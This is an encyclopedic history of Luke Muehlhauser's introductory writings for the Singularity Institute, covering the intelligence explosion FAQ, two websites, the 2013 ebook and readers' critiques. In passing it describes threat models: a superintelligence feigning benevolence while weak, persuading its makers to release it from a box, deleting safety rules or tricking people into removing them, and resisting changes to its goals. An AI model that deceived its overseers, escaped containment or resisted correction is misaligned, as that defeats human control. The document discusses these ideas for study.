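# Facing the Intelligence Explosion and the Singularity Institute's introductory websites, 2011 to 2013

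## The Singularity Institute in 2011 and the trouble with the word Singularity

*Facing the Intelligence Explosion* is a short ebook by Luke Muehlhauser about the possibility that self-improving machines could outgrow human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Muehlhauser directed at the time, published it in February 2013. It grew out of a series of web essays. Muehlhauser also wrote a FAQ and two small websites to explain the same worry to newcomers. For nearly all the time he was writing these works, MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "Singularity" had several meanings, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised a different one from the institute's.

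### What the institute feared and what it did

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, they wanted to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans, which is close to the opposite of the organisation's later position. In its early tax filings, which Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists, the institute said its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. It also began work on a programming language, Flare, but dropped it in 2003. During those years Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence, a mind much better than the best humans in practically every field, would not necessarily follow human morality. By 2010 the institute described its task as developing the theory of safe self-improving AI and raising humanity's chances of surviving new technology.

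*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) argued that a superintelligent machine could kill people out of indifference, rather than out of resentment as in science fiction. People need scarce resources to live, and the machine could use them for something else. If it took all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy because that served its goal better than keeping people alive, people would probably die, whatever the goal was. Such a machine would also have a reason to act benevolently while it was still weak, since its makers might otherwise destroy it. On this argument, good behaviour in an early system is poor evidence of what a stronger version would do.

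The institute's answer was "Friendly AI", a term for both a very powerful AI that stays beneficial to humanity and the research into building one. Yudkowsky had used the term since at least 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) described the design features that a benevolent AI would require. The 2010 definition is narrower and more useful. It describes an AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while the system improves itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained this stability with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not now want people to die. In the same way, an AI that already wants good outcomes should decline to rewrite itself into one that does not, provided that it can foresee the effects of its own changes. The designers' job is then to find a machine that prefers to be Friendly, rather than to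 add a separate module that restrains a machine with other preferences. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that human values are far too complicated to write down through introspection, so an AI might have to learn them by studying people.

In 2011 a very small group ran this programme. In an interview that September with Michael Anissimov, who handled the institute's media work, Muehlhauser put the staff at eight full-time people, four of them research fellows, and the cost of supporting them at $368,000 a year. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had talked to the staff in February and noted rough totals of $500,000 a year in spending and $500,000 to $700,000 in income, of which $250,000 came from the investor Peter Thiel. Besides writing papers, the institute hosted visiting fellows and held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which had begun at Stanford University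 in 2006.

Yudkowsky had started LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, in February 2009, seeding it with his own essays. He wanted a community of people who could think clearly about hard problems such as Friendly AI, and the institute recruited from it. Muehlhauser told Anissimov that outsiders did not understand why one organisation should work on both advanced AI and human rationality. For that reason, the institute was planning to hand the rationality training to a new organisation.

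### Good's argument

The institute's central idea, the "intelligence explosion", is older than the institute. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traced it to a 1959 text by the British statistician I. J. Good, who gave it that name in 1965. Muehlhauser also noted that Alan Turing had predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
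2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than people at designing machines. It can design one more intelligent than any that people could design, and since people designed it, that means one more intelligent than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same again, and so can its successor, until human intelligence is far behind.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The institute's whole programme addressed that condition.

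The philosopher David Chalmers, whose interest in the subject revived after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Summit, restated the argument so that readers could see what they would have to deny to reject it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will come before long, that AI+ will come soon after AI, and that AI++ will come soon after AI+. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning without wars or other disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention.

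In Chalmers's loose time limits, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

Chalmers conceded that the argument assumes a single thing called intelligence that we can compare across different systems, which an opponent might reject. The speed of the explosion is more doubtful still. Yudkowsky and colleagues granted that the easiest improvements come first, so a self-improving machine could run into diminishing returns. They expected a fast rise anyway. If the missing piece is software, then by the time somebody finds it there may be plenty of cheap hardware on which to run many fast copies. And humans, as the first species able to build a technological civilisation, may well be the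 least intelligent that could, which leaves a lot of room for greater intelligence. These are reasons to take a sudden explosion seriously, but they don't establish its rate, which the group said was hard to estimate.

### Three meanings of one word

Good never called his idea the Singularity. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought that term into the discussion in 1983, and others then used it to mean different things. In an essay for the institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the uses into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

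*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology, while people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong version holds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so anyone who extends them can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

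The *event horizon* view is Vinge's. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once something smarter takes over, the future will be stranger than most science fiction. The strong version of the claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, and to predict what a superhuman mind would do, you would likewise have to be as smart as that mind.

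The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea and the one Yudkowsky himself holds. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led to 0.9 others on average, the chain would end after about ten improvements in all, but at 1.1 it would keep growing until it reached a physical limit.

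Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge, who held that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress would leave the old curve once machines rather than people were doing the inventing. Yudkowsky complained of writers who mashed the schools into "Singularity paste", and he was more annoyed by a fourth meaning that readers picked up at third hand, in which the Singularity is a vague apocalypse for nerds, a "geek religion".

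The institute's work depended on separating these meanings of "Singularity". Friendly AI makes little sense if the strong event horizon claim is true, because nobody could say anything useful in advance about a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky and colleagues used Deep Blue to argue instead that people may be able to know a machine's goal even when they can't predict its moves. Nobody can tell by inspecting the program that it will beat the world champion, but an inspection might well show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

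Kurzweil posed a more practical difficulty, because newcomers were likely to have met the word through him. His popular 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, had brought it to a wide public. According to LessWrong's entry on the term, he extrapolates trends such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans, and puts the Singularity in 2045. A reader who came from that book to the Singularity Institute and its yearly Singularity Summit would expect similar projections and another date. The institute offered neither. It said that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and it suspected that AI was a software problem needing new insight, which faster chips would not solve by themselves. Chalmers also thought that software was the bottleneck. Confusing the institute's views with Kurzweil's could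 lead sceptics to dismiss it unheard, because someone who had found flaws in his projections might think they had also refuted Good's argument, which does not depend on them.

The institute had itself helped to mix the meanings of "Singularity". In 1996 Yudkowsky had argued from hardware that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, so once machines do the work, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, and he forecast a Singularity by 2021. Chalmers called this a "speed explosion" and noted that it is logically independent of Good's idea, since a machine can become faster without becoming cleverer. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. But the 2010 paper, published three years after he complained about such mixing, still opened by stating that later authors had called Good's intelligence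 explosion "the Singularity", and cited Kurzweil and Vinge for it.

### Muehlhauser and the question of rigour

Muehlhauser was a blogger before he joined the institute. He had studied psychology at university but preferred to teach himself. He ran a blog, which the wiki article *Luke Muehlhauser* identifies as Common Sense Atheism, and a podcast of interviews with philosophers and scientists. Losing his evangelical faith had made him want to understand how people come to be confidently wrong, and he later used that story in his essays. On LessWrong he quickly received more than 10,000 points of "karma", the site's count of readers' votes, which brought him to the institute's attention.

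He moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011 as an unpaid visiting fellow. Over the summer he taught at the institute's rationality camps, led the writing of its first strategic plan and wrote the first of his introductions. The board hired him as a research fellow on 1 September and made him Executive Director in November. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), which he posted as lukeprog, he said that going from first contact to Executive Director took him nine months.

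Within hours of his appointment, he invited questions on LessWrong. A commenter called quartz asked what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor", and said that essentially no academics believed it did high-quality research. Quartz argued against blaming this on academic prejudice. Yudkowsky had recently said that most of what one must know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AI in general. If so, quartz reasoned, ordinary AI researchers should be able to recognise good work by the institute, but they were not doing so; most of its publications were high-level arguments.

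"Essentially no academics" was an overstatement, though perhaps not a large one. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he was an academic and did believe it. Another participant reported that Chalmers considered the institute's work on decision theory a major advance and was frustrated that it had not reached the specialists. The participant conceded that such admirers were a minority. Karnofsky had formed a similar impression in February. He accepted many of the institute's most controversial views, including the danger of unfriendly AI, but saw few achievements he would call impressive. He thought its publications, which were in philosophy, were of questionable relevance.

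Muehlhauser replied on 10 December that he had once had the same complaint. In March 2011 he had urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals, partly to look more credible to donors and partly to avoid answering the same questions repeatedly. He changed his mind after a month in Berkeley. He argued that journals delayed publication by four months to two years, that their reviewers disliked anything that sounded weird, and that papers needed dozens of hours of polishing after the important thinking was done, all to reach fewer readers than a good blog post would. He preferred working papers and open collaboration online.

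Quartz, however, had meant a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within fifteen years. Muehlhauser agreed that this would take much more research, but added that nobody should publish instructions for building dangerous systems. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", saying that the conceptual work was complete and he needed to find people to write them. This is unlikely to have reassured doubters, who could not check conceptual work that existed in emails and in people's heads.

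Commenters under the transcript pressed him on this. One, bryjnar, said he had missed the crux and asked what progress the institute had made if it existed to solve problems in mathematics and computer science. Others objected that he kept saying "at Singularity Institute", without "the". One of them, komponisto, told him that it sounded like "a fly-by-night commercial outfit" and counted as mild evidence of a scam. Several readers agreed, but gwern dismissed the complaint as pedantry.

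Lukeprog conceded almost everything to bryjnar, and said he talked "almost non-stop" inside the institute about the need to publish. He thought only one of the papers he was then working on, about open problems in Friendly AI, could count as significant research progress. He called the others "platform" documents, and was writing them first because he thought nobody had yet set out even the basics clearly in one place.

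## The FAQ and the two introductory websites

Muehlhauser's first introduction for the institute was a list of questions and answers, which he announced on LessWrong in *Singularity FAQ* on 19 April 2011. Two small websites followed in August and December. He also outlined a much longer FAQ on Friendly AI and posted parts of it for comment, but never finished it.

| Text | Where readers found it | Date |
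|---|---|---|
| Singularity FAQ, later renamed Intelligence Explosion FAQ | The institute's own website | 19 April 2011 |
| Landing page on the intelligence explosion | IntelligenceExplosion.com | 7 August 2011 |
| Draft answers for the Friendly AI FAQ | LessWrong | November 2011 |
| Landing page on Friendly AI | Friendly-AI.com | 12 December 2011 |

### The Singularity FAQ

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, the version that survives on the institute's site, is a revision that was current in 2013. Its 22 questions fall into four parts: what an intelligence explosion is, how likely one is, what it would do, and how to make it go well. The text changed along with the title. The question that a reader cited in 2011 as "When will the Singularity happen?" now has "an intelligence explosion" in place of the disputed word.

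Muehlhauser gave the FAQ 62 numbered references, as in a journal article, and ended most answers with further reading. The least controversial claims have the most references. He cited papers in *Nature* and *Science* for a gene that improved the memory of mice and for Adam, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast. For claims particular to the institute, he relied on Yudkowsky's papers and one by Steve Omohundro, and the answer about keeping a superintelligence off the internet has no numbered references.

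The argument starts from the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Muehlhauser admitted that this was a bit vague. Under this definition, a chess computer doesn't qualify as intelligent because it succeeds in only one environment. A machine surpasses the human level when it achieves goals more effectively than people do across a wider range of settings, including social ones.

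The definition also leaves out consciousness. Muehlhauser relied on this to answer the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who had argued that certain machines could not have minds. He replied that an intelligence explosion needs only machines that solve problems. His answer to Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who denied that a computational machine could match human thought, is weaker. He said that the AI need not be a classical computational system, but much of the rest of the FAQ is about a machine that edits its own source code. A reader who agreed with Penrose would have little reason to expect such a machine.

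Legg's definition measures how well an agent reaches its goals but does not specify what those goals are. Muehlhauser argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to share human motives unless its makers copied a brain. He did expect almost any superintelligence to want to improve itself, gather resources, protect itself and keep its goal unchanged, because these would help it achieve whatever final goal it had.

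He then named two features of any superintelligence that would defeat the usual safety proposals:

- *Superpower*: the machine can reshape the world so effectively that its methods will confound what people expected and wanted.
- *Literalness*: the machine acts on the mechanisms its designers built, whatever they had hoped those mechanisms would do.

### Why the simple remedies fail

One proposal is to confine the machine to a "box", where it answers questions but has no internet connection. Muehlhauser gave three reasons to doubt this would work. The machine could do more of what its makers wanted if it had outside access, so they would be tempted to let it out. It might also persuade them to release it. Finally, other laboratories would build their own superintelligences within "weeks or decades", and somebody would fail to contain one.

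Another proposal is to add rules, such as filters that cancel harmful actions. Such a rule is an obstacle to a machine with a different goal. The machine could delete the rule from its code, build a second machine without it, or trick people into removing it. Adding more rules only prolongs a contest between human designers and a much cleverer machine.

Putting the ban on harm inside the goal avoids this contest, since the machine would then not want to remove it. But harm is hard to define. If it means pain, the machine could rewire people to feel none. Listing every forbidden action instead would be like writing a cake recipe that lists only what to leave out.

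Maximising something good has the same problem. A machine built to minimise suffering might kill everyone, because dead people don't suffer. One built to maximise pleasure might alter human brains so that people are happiest sitting in jars, which could be easier than running a society that suits them as they are. The first version had "would" in several of these sentences, and Muehlhauser changed some to "might" after readers complained.

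One reader of the *Singularity FAQ* disputed Muehlhauser's claim that a machine forbidden to thwart human desires could simply rewire them. The reader argued that people want to keep their desires, so rewiring them would break the rule. Muehlhauser answered that human wishes would be no match for a superintelligence. This missed the point, because the reader was asking what the rule permitted, not whether people could defend themselves.

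Another commenter gave a much better answer by asking whose desires count and when. If the rule covers whoever is alive in the future, the machine can turn people into beings who are easy to satisfy. If it covers only the desires people had on the day the machine started, nobody can ever change their mind.

Perhaps the machine could keep updating its goal as people change. Call the goal based on today's desires U₁ and the one based on tomorrow's U₂. The machine now has two options:

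1. It keeps the updating mechanism. Tomorrow it will pursue U₂, and the world will end up as good as possible by that standard.
2. It removes the mechanism. It will go on pursuing U₁, and the world will end up as good as possible by today's standard.

The machine makes this choice while it still has U₁. The best world by U₂ is generally not the best by U₁, so the machine removes the mechanism, and people are stuck with the desires they have today. The first reader objected that people also desire to be able to change their minds. The commenter replied that the machine could honour that desire and still steer them, through very persuasive conversation or by arranging which philosophers they met. The FAQ included none of this and kept the original one-line claim.

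Muehlhauser described one more ambitious proposal, Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). A first AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Where those wishes agreed, they would become the superintelligence's goals. This would avoid making one period's morals permanent. Muehlhauser wrote that if the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with the most progressive values of their time, the result would have been horrifying, and that people today have no better reason than the Greeks had to think they have reached the height of moral progress. He added that some people doubted humanity's wishes would converge.

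Muehlhauser argued that even a perfect description of good values would not be enough, because many kinds of AI have no "slot" to put it in. His examples were brain emulations, evolutionary algorithms, neural networks and reinforcement learning. He called building a system that pursues a chosen goal, and keeps it while rewriting itself, "perhaps the primary difficulty". Vladimir Nesov, who helped moderate LessWrong, thought this claim was unwarranted. Muehlhauser admitted that some of his colleagues also disagreed, and kept the word "perhaps".

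### The tank photographs

If nobody can write morality down, a machine might learn it from examples. People would rate thousands of actions, laws and character traits, and the machine would look for the principles behind the ratings. Muehlhauser noted that people disagree about the ratings, and that cases from today's world may be a poor guide to a world that a superintelligence has transformed. He also worried that the machine might learn the wrong principle from a coincidence in the examples, which he illustrated with a parable from a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky.

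Researchers want a machine to spot camouflaged tanks. They take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the machine on half of each set and test it on the rest. It classifies every test photograph correctly, but does badly on new ones. The researchers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the machine had learned to recognise the weather.

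Nesov objected that this was "a textbook error in machine learning methodology", and so a poor illustration of a fundamental problem unless Muehlhauser could show that the same thing would happen with a superintelligence. Muehlhauser replied that a textbook error nobody had yet solved was a good match. The exchange ended with Nesov asking what he meant, since practitioners routinely solved this error, which was how it had got into the textbooks.

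Nesov was right about the photographs. Anyone who suspects that the weather misled the machine can photograph tanks in sunshine. But the researchers in the story had made the standard check by holding back half their pictures, and the machine passed because both halves contained the same coincidence. Only pictures from elsewhere exposed the mistake. For a superintelligence, the equivalent test would need examples from the transformed world that Muehlhauser had just mentioned, and nobody can collect those beforehand. The parable is therefore more convincing when combined with his point about changed circumstances than alone. Nesov also objected to that point, saying that people formed their morals in the present world too and might judge badly in a very different one. Muehlhauser said only that he had not denied it.

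### Forecasts and an arithmetical slip

Muehlhauser listed eleven forecasts and polls in answer to the question of when an intelligence explosion would come.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Human-level machines; a "profound and disruptive transformation" | 2030; 2045 |
| Justin Rattner, Intel | Human and artificial intelligence merge | By 2048 |
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | AI surpasses humans | Well before 2050 |
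| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Intelligence explosion | By 2060 |
| David Chalmers | Intelligence explosion | More likely than not by 2100 |
| Michael Nielsen, quantum computing expert | Intelligence explosion by 2100 | Probability of 0.2% to about 70% |
| Rodney Brooks and Douglas Hofstadter | Intelligence explosion | Possible, but probably not this century |
| 26 writers on emerging technology, 2005 | Human-level machines | Median 2085 |
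| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Human-level machines | 41% said never |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | Superintelligence, given massive new funding | 50% by 2045, 90% by 2100 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | Human-level machines | 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |

The early reader who had mentioned the old heading complained that this list mixed different events, and that what Kurzweil expected in 2045 had little in common with what Yudkowsky expected by 2060. Muehlhauser said he had fixed it. The later version includes descriptions of what most of the forecasters were predicting, but all the forecasts still appear under a question about the intelligence explosion, even though several of the polls were only about human-level machines. Chalmers's better-than-even odds were also for human-level AI.

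The list shows how little the experts agreed. Nielsen's range probably comes from his blog post *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), and its top is 350 times its bottom. The two conference polls with the earliest medians also had audiences with a special interest in the subject. Muehlhauser warned that people who attended AGI-09 already thought general AI plausible in the near term. He did not give the same warning about the Oxford figures, from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), though it may apply to them too.

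Elsewhere in the FAQ, he made an arithmetic mistake. He imagined a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of all the cells and connections in a human brain, running a million times faster than the original, and wrote that it could do more thinking in one second than a normal person does in 31 years. At that speed, it would do about 11.6 days of thinking in one second. Thirty-one years is nearly a billion seconds, so the claim is too high by a factor of about a thousand. Muehlhauser may have swapped the units, since the emulation would do a year of thinking in about 31.6 seconds.

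The corrected figure is still startling, since a century of thinking would take less than an hour, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the larger one. Readers had looked closely at this passage, and one had asked Muehlhauser how an emulation could run so fast. He added a note that circuits communicate faster than neurons. The 31 years remained in MIRI's copy, which was last modified in November 2015.

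### IntelligenceExplosion.com

A list of 22 questions is a lot for someone who has only just heard of the idea, so for newcomers Muehlhauser borrowed a format from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom had made short websites, called landing pages, that each introduced one idea and linked to the literature on it. They covered existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), the simulation argument (that we may be living in a computer simulation) and anthropics (how to reason from evidence that depends on somebody being there to observe it).

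The Singularity Institute announced its own landing page on 7 August 2011. MIRI's *New Intelligence Explosion Website* promised an easy introduction for "laymen and researchers alike". In the LessWrong post *IntelligenceExplosion.com*, lukeprog (2011) said he had simplified the style code from Bostrom's anthropics page. He asked readers to send corrections and additions to the bibliography, as he had done for the FAQ.

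The opening text, which William Hertling copied onto his blog, summarizes the FAQ's argument in three paragraphs. Machines already prove theorems, detect underwater mines and play chess. One day a machine may start the repeated self-improvement that Good described. Humans dominate the planet through intelligence, so a machine cleverer than the whole human species put together would gain "unprecedented powers to reshape reality" and could use them for any goal it happened to have.

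A reader commenting on *IntelligenceExplosion.com graphic redesign* identified the weak point of this summary. The reader argued that humans became dominant through social organisation, which takes a different kind of intelligence from proving theorems or finding mines. A program that became as good as possible at writing programs might therefore be no good at dominating the world. The same reader complained of "dubious ambiguous assertions not accompanied by arguments". The FAQ at least partly answers the objection about social organisation, because Legg's definition covers every kind of environment, including social ones. The landing page started with a list of narrow skills and ended with world-changing power, but had no room for the definition that was supposed to connect them.

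It was hard to please both audiences with one page. A commenter called shokwave wanted Muehlhauser to replace "light cone", the physics term for the region of space and time that an event can affect, with something like "our part of the universe". Others asked him to distinguish an intelligence explosion from recursive self-improvement, or to stop calling it "the" intelligence explosion, as though it were a single scheduled event. He made that last change.

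The picture caused the most trouble. Muehlhauser first used an animation of people building an artificial brain that then enlarged itself. AdeleneDawner, who already understood the idea, took a while to work out what the picture meant, and omslin said that animated images looked unprofessional. Muehlhauser replaced it with a scale of intelligence on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein are all far below a future AI. The scale shows that the village idiot and Einstein are close together when other animals are included. steven0461 feared that the picture would look like hyperbole without that explanation. But shokwave liked it, and argued that people easily grasp how a machine might improve itself and resist only the idea that it would become far more intelligent than Einstein.

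Muehlhauser admitted that he did not do web design and that the first version looked almost identical to Bostrom's anthropics site. A LessWrong user, Lightwave, offered to redesign it for free and finished within nine days of the first email. One of Bostrom's readers told him that a ".com" address made his site look slightly cranky, and he reported in *existential-risk.org by Nick Bostrom* that he had moved to ".org". Muehlhauser kept ".com" for both of his sites. IntelligenceExplosion.com now hosts the 2013 ebook.

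### Friendly-AI.com and the FAQ he did not finish

Friendly-AI.com followed on 12 December 2011, two days after Muehlhauser answered the complaints about the institute's lack of rigour. He told LessWrong that the site was less ambitious than the original plan but served its purpose. Lightwave also designed this site. It had links, a media page and a short FAQ with suggested books and papers, which one reader found especially helpful.

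The site also carried portraits of eight people who had written about AI, including Bostrom, Chalmers, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, presumably to show newcomers that serious people worked on the subject. In the comments, however, one reader asked with some embarrassment for photographs without a "serial killer vibe". Several agreed that Hanson looked evil, although one of them hoped his picture would stay.

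One reader said that ending the site's list of associated researchers with "and others" made it less prestigious. A person on the list was flattered, but felt more like someone who had written a couple of simple papers in his spare time. Another reader objected that the site called Friendly AI a problem of cognitive science without arguing for that claim. The missing "the" before "Singularity Institute" came up again.

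Muehlhauser had meanwhile been working on a much larger FAQ. In *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ*, he outlined five parts, with longer and more detailed answers than those in the Singularity FAQ. The parts on basic concepts and on the need for Friendly AI had ten questions each. The last part had nine open research problems, such as how an AI can keep its goal after discovering that the world is not made of the things its makers used to define that goal. The two parts on solutions were nearly empty. The part on CEV had one question and an ellipsis, and the part on alternatives to CEV had only an ellipsis.

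Kaj Sotala offered him questions from an earlier Singularity FAQ that Sotala had compiled with Tom McCabe, though Sotala had never been happy with the answers. One was whether the institute was just another doomsday cult. Other commenters asked who the FAQ was for, why more university groups did not work on Friendly AI, and why the institute did not publish its literature reviews. One asked why a person who knew less about AI than the experts should accept an argument that had failed to convince the experts.

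Commenters read the drafts that Muehlhauser posted in November just as closely. His answer to "What is Friendly AI?" repeated the passage on superpower and literalness, and a commenter warned that "superpower" would remind people of low-status fiction. Under the draft on the meaning of the Singularity, someone pointed out that Vinge's 1993 article never mentions an event horizon. Wikipedia credited Vinge with a comparison to black holes, but its source was a page on the institute's own website, and that page cited no sources.

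MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) mentions updates to IntelligenceExplosion.com among the month's smaller jobs but does not mention the Friendly AI FAQ. By then Muehlhauser was writing separately for academics and laymen. He was working on an academic overview, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, with his colleague Anna Salamon, and had written six chapters that month of *Facing the Singularity*, an online book for laymen.

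## The argument of Facing the Intelligence Explosion

Muehlhauser opened *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* by predicting that machines will surpass human intelligence this century and that nothing in history will matter more. He left the argument for this until later. The first of the fifteen short chapters is about himself, and the next five are about how people think, because he expected readers who reasoned badly to reject the later chapters.

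### The former believer

In *My Own Story* Muehlhauser presented his loss of faith as evidence about how far readers should trust him. He had once been certain of nonsense, and had changed his mind. In 2010 he read Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine and realised that his beliefs already implied its conclusion. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, decided that an intelligence explosion was likely, and dropped his other projects.

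Muehlhauser knew that his story might sound like that of a man who was brought up to expect the end of the world and the arrival of an all-powerful being, lost that belief, missed the sense of purpose, and found a replacement. He replied that his psychology didn't affect the evidence about AI, though he admitted that it was relevant to how far readers should trust him. He said that he had never felt Christ's return was imminent, but admitted to a taste for "epic" things such as the film *Avatar*. He also pointed out that close readers of his atheism blog had followed him to LessWrong because they respected his honesty. This last reply was his weakest, since a fanatic can have loyal followers too.

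One LessWrong reader feared that people would take the chapter to mean "I used to have traditional religion. Now I have Singularitarianism!", when the comparison with religion was already the most common criticism of the idea. Another reader, wary of the subject, was reassured that Muehlhauser discussed the problem openly. A third asked how one paragraph of ordinary prose could justify devoting a life to something. Somebody replied that one paragraph could have told a good physicist how to derive quantum mechanics fifty years early, and the third reader asked whether Muehlhauser was that competent in the fields behind AI.

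### Rationality before AI

Muehlhauser was writing partly for atheists and sceptics, who already knew rules such as Occam's razor and "correlation does not imply causation". In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* he called these rules a useful grab bag with no mathematical foundation. He called what was missing "technical rationality". One half of it is logic and probability theory, which cover what people should believe, and decision theory, which covers how they should act on their beliefs and desires. The other half is the psychology of how people break the rules of these theories, including through cognitive biases.

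In *Why Spock is Not Rational*, he distinguished rationality from the coldness of Mr. Spock in *Star Trek*, arguing that a rational person will use intuition and emotion whenever they lead to better results.

*The Laws of Thought* illustrates expected value with an example. You have an injured leg and want ice cream from a stand across a freeway, and you could send your young daughter. Ice cream is worth 40 units to you and her death −274,000. If she has a 60% chance of getting the ice cream and a 5% chance of dying, and the other outcomes cancel out, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 − 0.05 × 274,000 = −13,676, so you shouldn't send her. Muehlhauser thought that people who rejected this kind of reasoning would end up believing that machines become kinder as they get smarter, or that human wants are easy to specify.

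*The Crazy Robot's Rebellion* describes errors in human reasoning. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken philosophy graduate, Linda, to students, who rated her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She cannot be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Muehlhauser applied such findings to AI in *Not Built to Think About AI*. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and their only examples of superhuman AI come from films, in which the heroes usually win.

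He used the biases mainly to argue against optimists. He argued that a good outcome needs several things to go right together, while things can go wrong in many separate ways. But the Linda problem also applies to his own conclusion, which requires that human-level AI arrives, improves itself far beyond people and has the wrong goals, and that nobody can stop it. Each added condition makes the whole story less probable, however convincing the details are.

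Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded the AGI conference series, disputed the argument's foundation in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* in January 2012. He said that ordinary scientific reasoning had produced mathematics and technology, but that technical rationality had no such record. He also questioned Muehlhauser's derivation of probability theory, which relied partly on the assumption that two ways of calculating a probability should give the same answer. Goertzel replied that only a mind with unlimited computing power could achieve this, so the proof didn't apply to any real mind.

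Muehlhauser had partly conceded the point in the book, where he wrote that brains are too slow for explicit calculation and must approximate. The proofs may still describe an ideal, but they don't show that the "thousands of hours" of study he recommended would improve anyone's judgement about AI. Goertzel hurt his standing with LessWrong's readers by adding that he strongly suspected precognition and extrasensory perception were real. He used probability theory in his own AI designs but still disagreed with the institute about how dangerous AI was.

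### Intelligence as efficiency

In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* Muehlhauser borrowed a party game in which players describe a thing without using its name. He began with the definition he had used in the FAQ, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and found a fault in it. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more, but he would be no cleverer. So he divided by what the agent spends:

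intelligence = optimisation power ÷ resources used

Optimisation power is an agent's ability to get what it wants in many kinds of situations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, suggested dividing it by the resources the agent starts with, because acquiring more resources is part of what a clever agent does.

The two formulas can give very different results. Suppose two agents start with $1,000 each. One spends it and achieves one unit of its goal. The other invests it, ends up with $1 million, spends it all and achieves 100 units. Under Muehlhauser's formula the investor is one tenth as intelligent as the other agent, but under Tallinn's it is 100 times as intelligent. The dangerous machine in the book gathers resources, so Tallinn's version suits the argument better. Muehlhauser accepted the correction but left it out of the chapter because it would break the flow.

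Neither formula depends on what the goal is. Goertzel used a similar definition but was uneasy about this feature. A machine that rearranged every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would count as intelligent, yet the goal seemed to him stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". He admitted that this was only an intuition. Muehlhauser's definition excludes the objection by stipulation, which keeps the discussion clear but can't be used to establish what goals real machines will have.

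The next chapters argue against reasons for comfort. In *Superstition in Retreat*, Muehlhauser argued that brains work by processing information and that other materials can do this too. He concluded that AI "must come, if scientific progress continues". A reader asked whether "must" meant that AI was inevitable, that science needed it or that people had a duty to build it. The argument shows only that human-level AI is possible, so it supports none of these readings. People would still have to choose to build it.

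Machines would not stop at the human level either. *Plenty of Room Above Us* lists their advantages. Signals in a machine can travel about four million times faster than signals in a human nerve fibre, which move at 75 metres per second. A machine can be as large as a building, carry out long chains of steps quickly and edit its own code. Its designers can also make its reasoning follow probability theory more closely.

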